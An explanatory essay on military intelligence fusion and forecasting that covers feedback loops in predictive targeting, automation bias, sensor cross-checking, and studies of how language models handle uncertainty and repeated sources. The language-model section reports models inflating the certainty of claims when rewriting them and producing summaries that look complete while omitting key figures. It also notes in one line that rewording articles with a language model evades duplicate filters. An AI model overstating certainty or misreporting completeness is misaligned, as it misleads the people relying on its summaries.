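Raven Sentry was somewhat overconfident, since attacks occurred about 70 percent of the time when it gave them a probability of 80 to 90 percent. Double counting could explain the gap, because a news story, a social media post and an incident record may well describe the same event. But useful warnings could also explain it, if commanders reinforced a town and the insurgents called off their attack. The published figures are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

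Past incident reports could also bias the forecasts. Soldiers at an outpost may log every rocket in their district, while almost no one records attacks in a district the government has abandoned. A model trained on those logs learns to predict few attacks in the second district. Satellite images cover both districts, but they may not correct the bias, because the model learns to interpret them using the same attack records. New reports from the same outposts would not reveal the bias. The problem would have grown as troops left, because fewer reports can look like fewer attacks. The 2021 withdrawal ended the project before anyone could study such effects for long.

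### When forecasts decide where to look

If an army also uses forecasts to choose where to collect data, a small initial bias can sustain itself. Suppose two districts each have 20 incidents a month, and observers record 80 percent of a district's incidents when a drone is overhead but only 20 percent when it isn't. In the first month commanders happen to send the drone to district A, so the records show 16 incidents there and four in district B. A model trained on these records forecasts more incidents in A, so commanders keep sending the drone there. After a year the records show 192 incidents in A and 48 in B, although the districts are equally dangerous.

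*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analysed this problem for police patrols and showed that software could keep sending officers to the same neighbourhood regardless of the true crime rates. It proposed giving less weight to incidents that officers discovered because the software had sent them there. In the drone example, dividing each count by the share of incidents observers can record gives 20 for both districts. An army rarely knows that share but can estimate it by sending some flights to randomly chosen places.

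American analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq in 2002. That spring they saw more tanker lorries at ammunition depots and inferred that Iraq was moving, and therefore making, chemical weapons. But in March the United States had greatly expanded its satellite photography of suspected sites, so at least part of the increase in sightings may have come from taking more pictures. For some depots, analysts had no regular earlier pictures to compare. After the invasion, analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites and concluded that the activity there had been ordinary maintenance and supply.

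### What language models keep and lose

Armies increasingly use language models to summarise reports from many sources. The published tests mostly involve science, medicine, news and disaster relief, but the losses they measure would matter just as much in intelligence.

Language models can make a claim sound more certain when they rewrite it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports. Depending on the model and task, the models changed the expressed certainty in 12.5 to 75 percent of cases, and most raised it more often than they lowered it. When one model repeatedly paraphrased its own versions of X-ray findings, the share of findings with increased certainty rose from 20 percent after one round to 40 percent after five. An intelligence report that is summarized several times could also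 end up sounding more certain than its source.

In rewrites of whole X-ray reports, however, certainty changed in only 2 to 5 percent of sentences. Military observations are more like X-ray findings than scientific claims because they describe a particular case, so the loss in one careful rewrite may be modest. Asking the models to preserve certainty roughly balanced increases and decreases, but certainty still changed in about 40 percent of the rewritten scientific sentences.

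Dates and attributions survive better when they have their own labelled fields. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) had two models compress eight notes into 25 words or fewer. One model preserved a claim's standing, such as "unconfirmed", 30 percent of the time when the note used labelled fields and 14 percent when it used brackets. The other preserved it 56 percent of the time with fields and 41 percent with brackets. The fields worked less well when sources disagreed, because the form had room for only one source. NATO's letter-and-number grades already work like labelled fields, so a database could keep them with little effort.

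A summary can also look complete while lacking important facts. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, had models write disaster situation reports from social media posts. By one measure, the best set covered as many of the expected topics as professional reports on the same cyclone. But across three disasters, the machine-written reports contained only 5 to 11 percent of the figures in official reports from the same day, and they gave the date, issuer and authority less consistently. Between 85 and 90 percent of the numbers in the machine-written reports appeared in the posts, so the models had not invented most of them. Most of the official figures were missing from the posts, so no summary of them could have recovered those figures.

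Models detect contradictions between documents more reliably than they report them. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) found that most kinds of conflict between documents leave a clear trace in a model's internal activity. In *ConflictScore* (2026), Liu, Halfaker and colleagues had a model check each claim against each document separately, and it classified about 93 percent of cases correctly. Yet when three models answered questions from documents that disagreed, about half of the claims in their answers conflicted with at least one document. Asking the models for balanced answers hardly changed this. A separate check of each claim is therefore more promising than an instruction to be careful.

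Repetition can mislead models as it misled the readers of the Niger reports. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on false claims about invented people. When the claims appeared in three identical reprints instead of one report, acceptance rose from 6 to 71 percent in one small model and from 21 to 90 percent in another. A note that the reprints shared one source made little difference to either. One of the two larger models accepted 93 percent of the claims after a single report, while the other accepted none once it saw the note.

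Software can remove copies before they reach a model, but only if it detects them. The researchers' text-matching program found 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 versions that language models had reworded. A propaganda network could therefore evade such a filter cheaply by using a language model to reword its articles.

Some newer models follow an instruction to count each source once, but the instruction is not always right. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources. When the reports from each source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because they had discarded real evidence. GPT-6 Luna gave the answer the instruction called for in only 165 of 744 cases, yet on average its answers moved closer to the correct probability.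 The instruction does give the correct answer when the reports from each source are pure copies, so someone still has to find out how the reports depend on each other.

Using several AI agents does not remove the problem. Agents that share a model, a document collection or a tool may provide much less independent information than one would expect from their number, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026). The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found no system that fully met its standard of traceable claims, calibrated confidence, visible disagreements and human review.

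### How people judge the advice

A person who receives a fused result might still catch its errors. Kahn and colleagues tested this with 236 West Point cadets and 702 young, university-educated members of the public. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. For the trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8 and 18 percent after adjustment for differences between the groups.

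The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is probably too high, because the definition counts any unchanged answer as a rejection, which would include answers that already matched the advice. The 516 cadet trials are about as many as the design would produce if such cases were included.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of trials, against 4.6 percent for an adviser still in testing). The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description did not help cadets tell them apart. The researchers call the cadets' response good calibration, and outside the experiment it often would be, but an officer could also trust a program because it is well tested, even though its database is ten years old.

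The participants could also see the aircraft, whereas an officer with a list of coordinates may have nothing to check them against. And the experiment could not test what people miss when a system gives no warning. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this with a simple flight simulator. When an automated aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. Staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike were likewise treating the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong.

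### When cross-checking works

How much a second source helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first source's and on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each of two sensors detects 80 percent of missile launchers and mistakes 10 percent of lorries for launchers.

| Rule | Launchers detected | Lorries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 80% | 10% |
| Either sensor is enough, independent errors | 96% | 19% |
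| Both must agree, independent errors | 64% | 1% |
| Either rule, identical errors | 80% | 10% |

Requiring both sensors to agree makes sense before a strike, because it removes most false alarms. Accepting a detection from either sensor suits an air-raid warning, where missing a missile is worse than sending people to shelter needlessly. Neither rule helps if the sensors make identical errors.

Sensors are most likely to err independently when they measure different physical properties. For example, a thermal camera can reveal that a launcher is a wooden decoy, and satellite radar can reveal that a ship's broadcast is false. Two optical cameras offer much less protection against error when the same smoke obscures both their views.

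It also matters that different organizations control the sources, since a unit can stage or select its own video. Satellite imagery from another service is a better check, as long as that service's analysts label it before they read the unit's report.

Dates show whether two sources really contradict each other. An old record that lists a building as a barracks and a new picture that shows it as a clinic may each have been correct when made. If the software has both dates, it can treat the difference as a change of use. Without either date, it may reject the picture because five old records contradict it, even though those records were all copied from one another.

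Staff also need to agree in advance on how to handle disagreements between sources, because a commander in a hurry will be tempted to choose the convenient source. They could agree to suspend a strike when any recent source suggests civilian use and send the evidence to an analyst who has not seen the target file. Because an enemy can fake signs of civilian use, the analyst would need the power to reject the new evidence as well as the old. The database should keep both answers, with sources and dates, even after the analyst decides. Otherwise the next reader will see a single undisputed entry and may count it as independent confirmation of the source the analyst chose.
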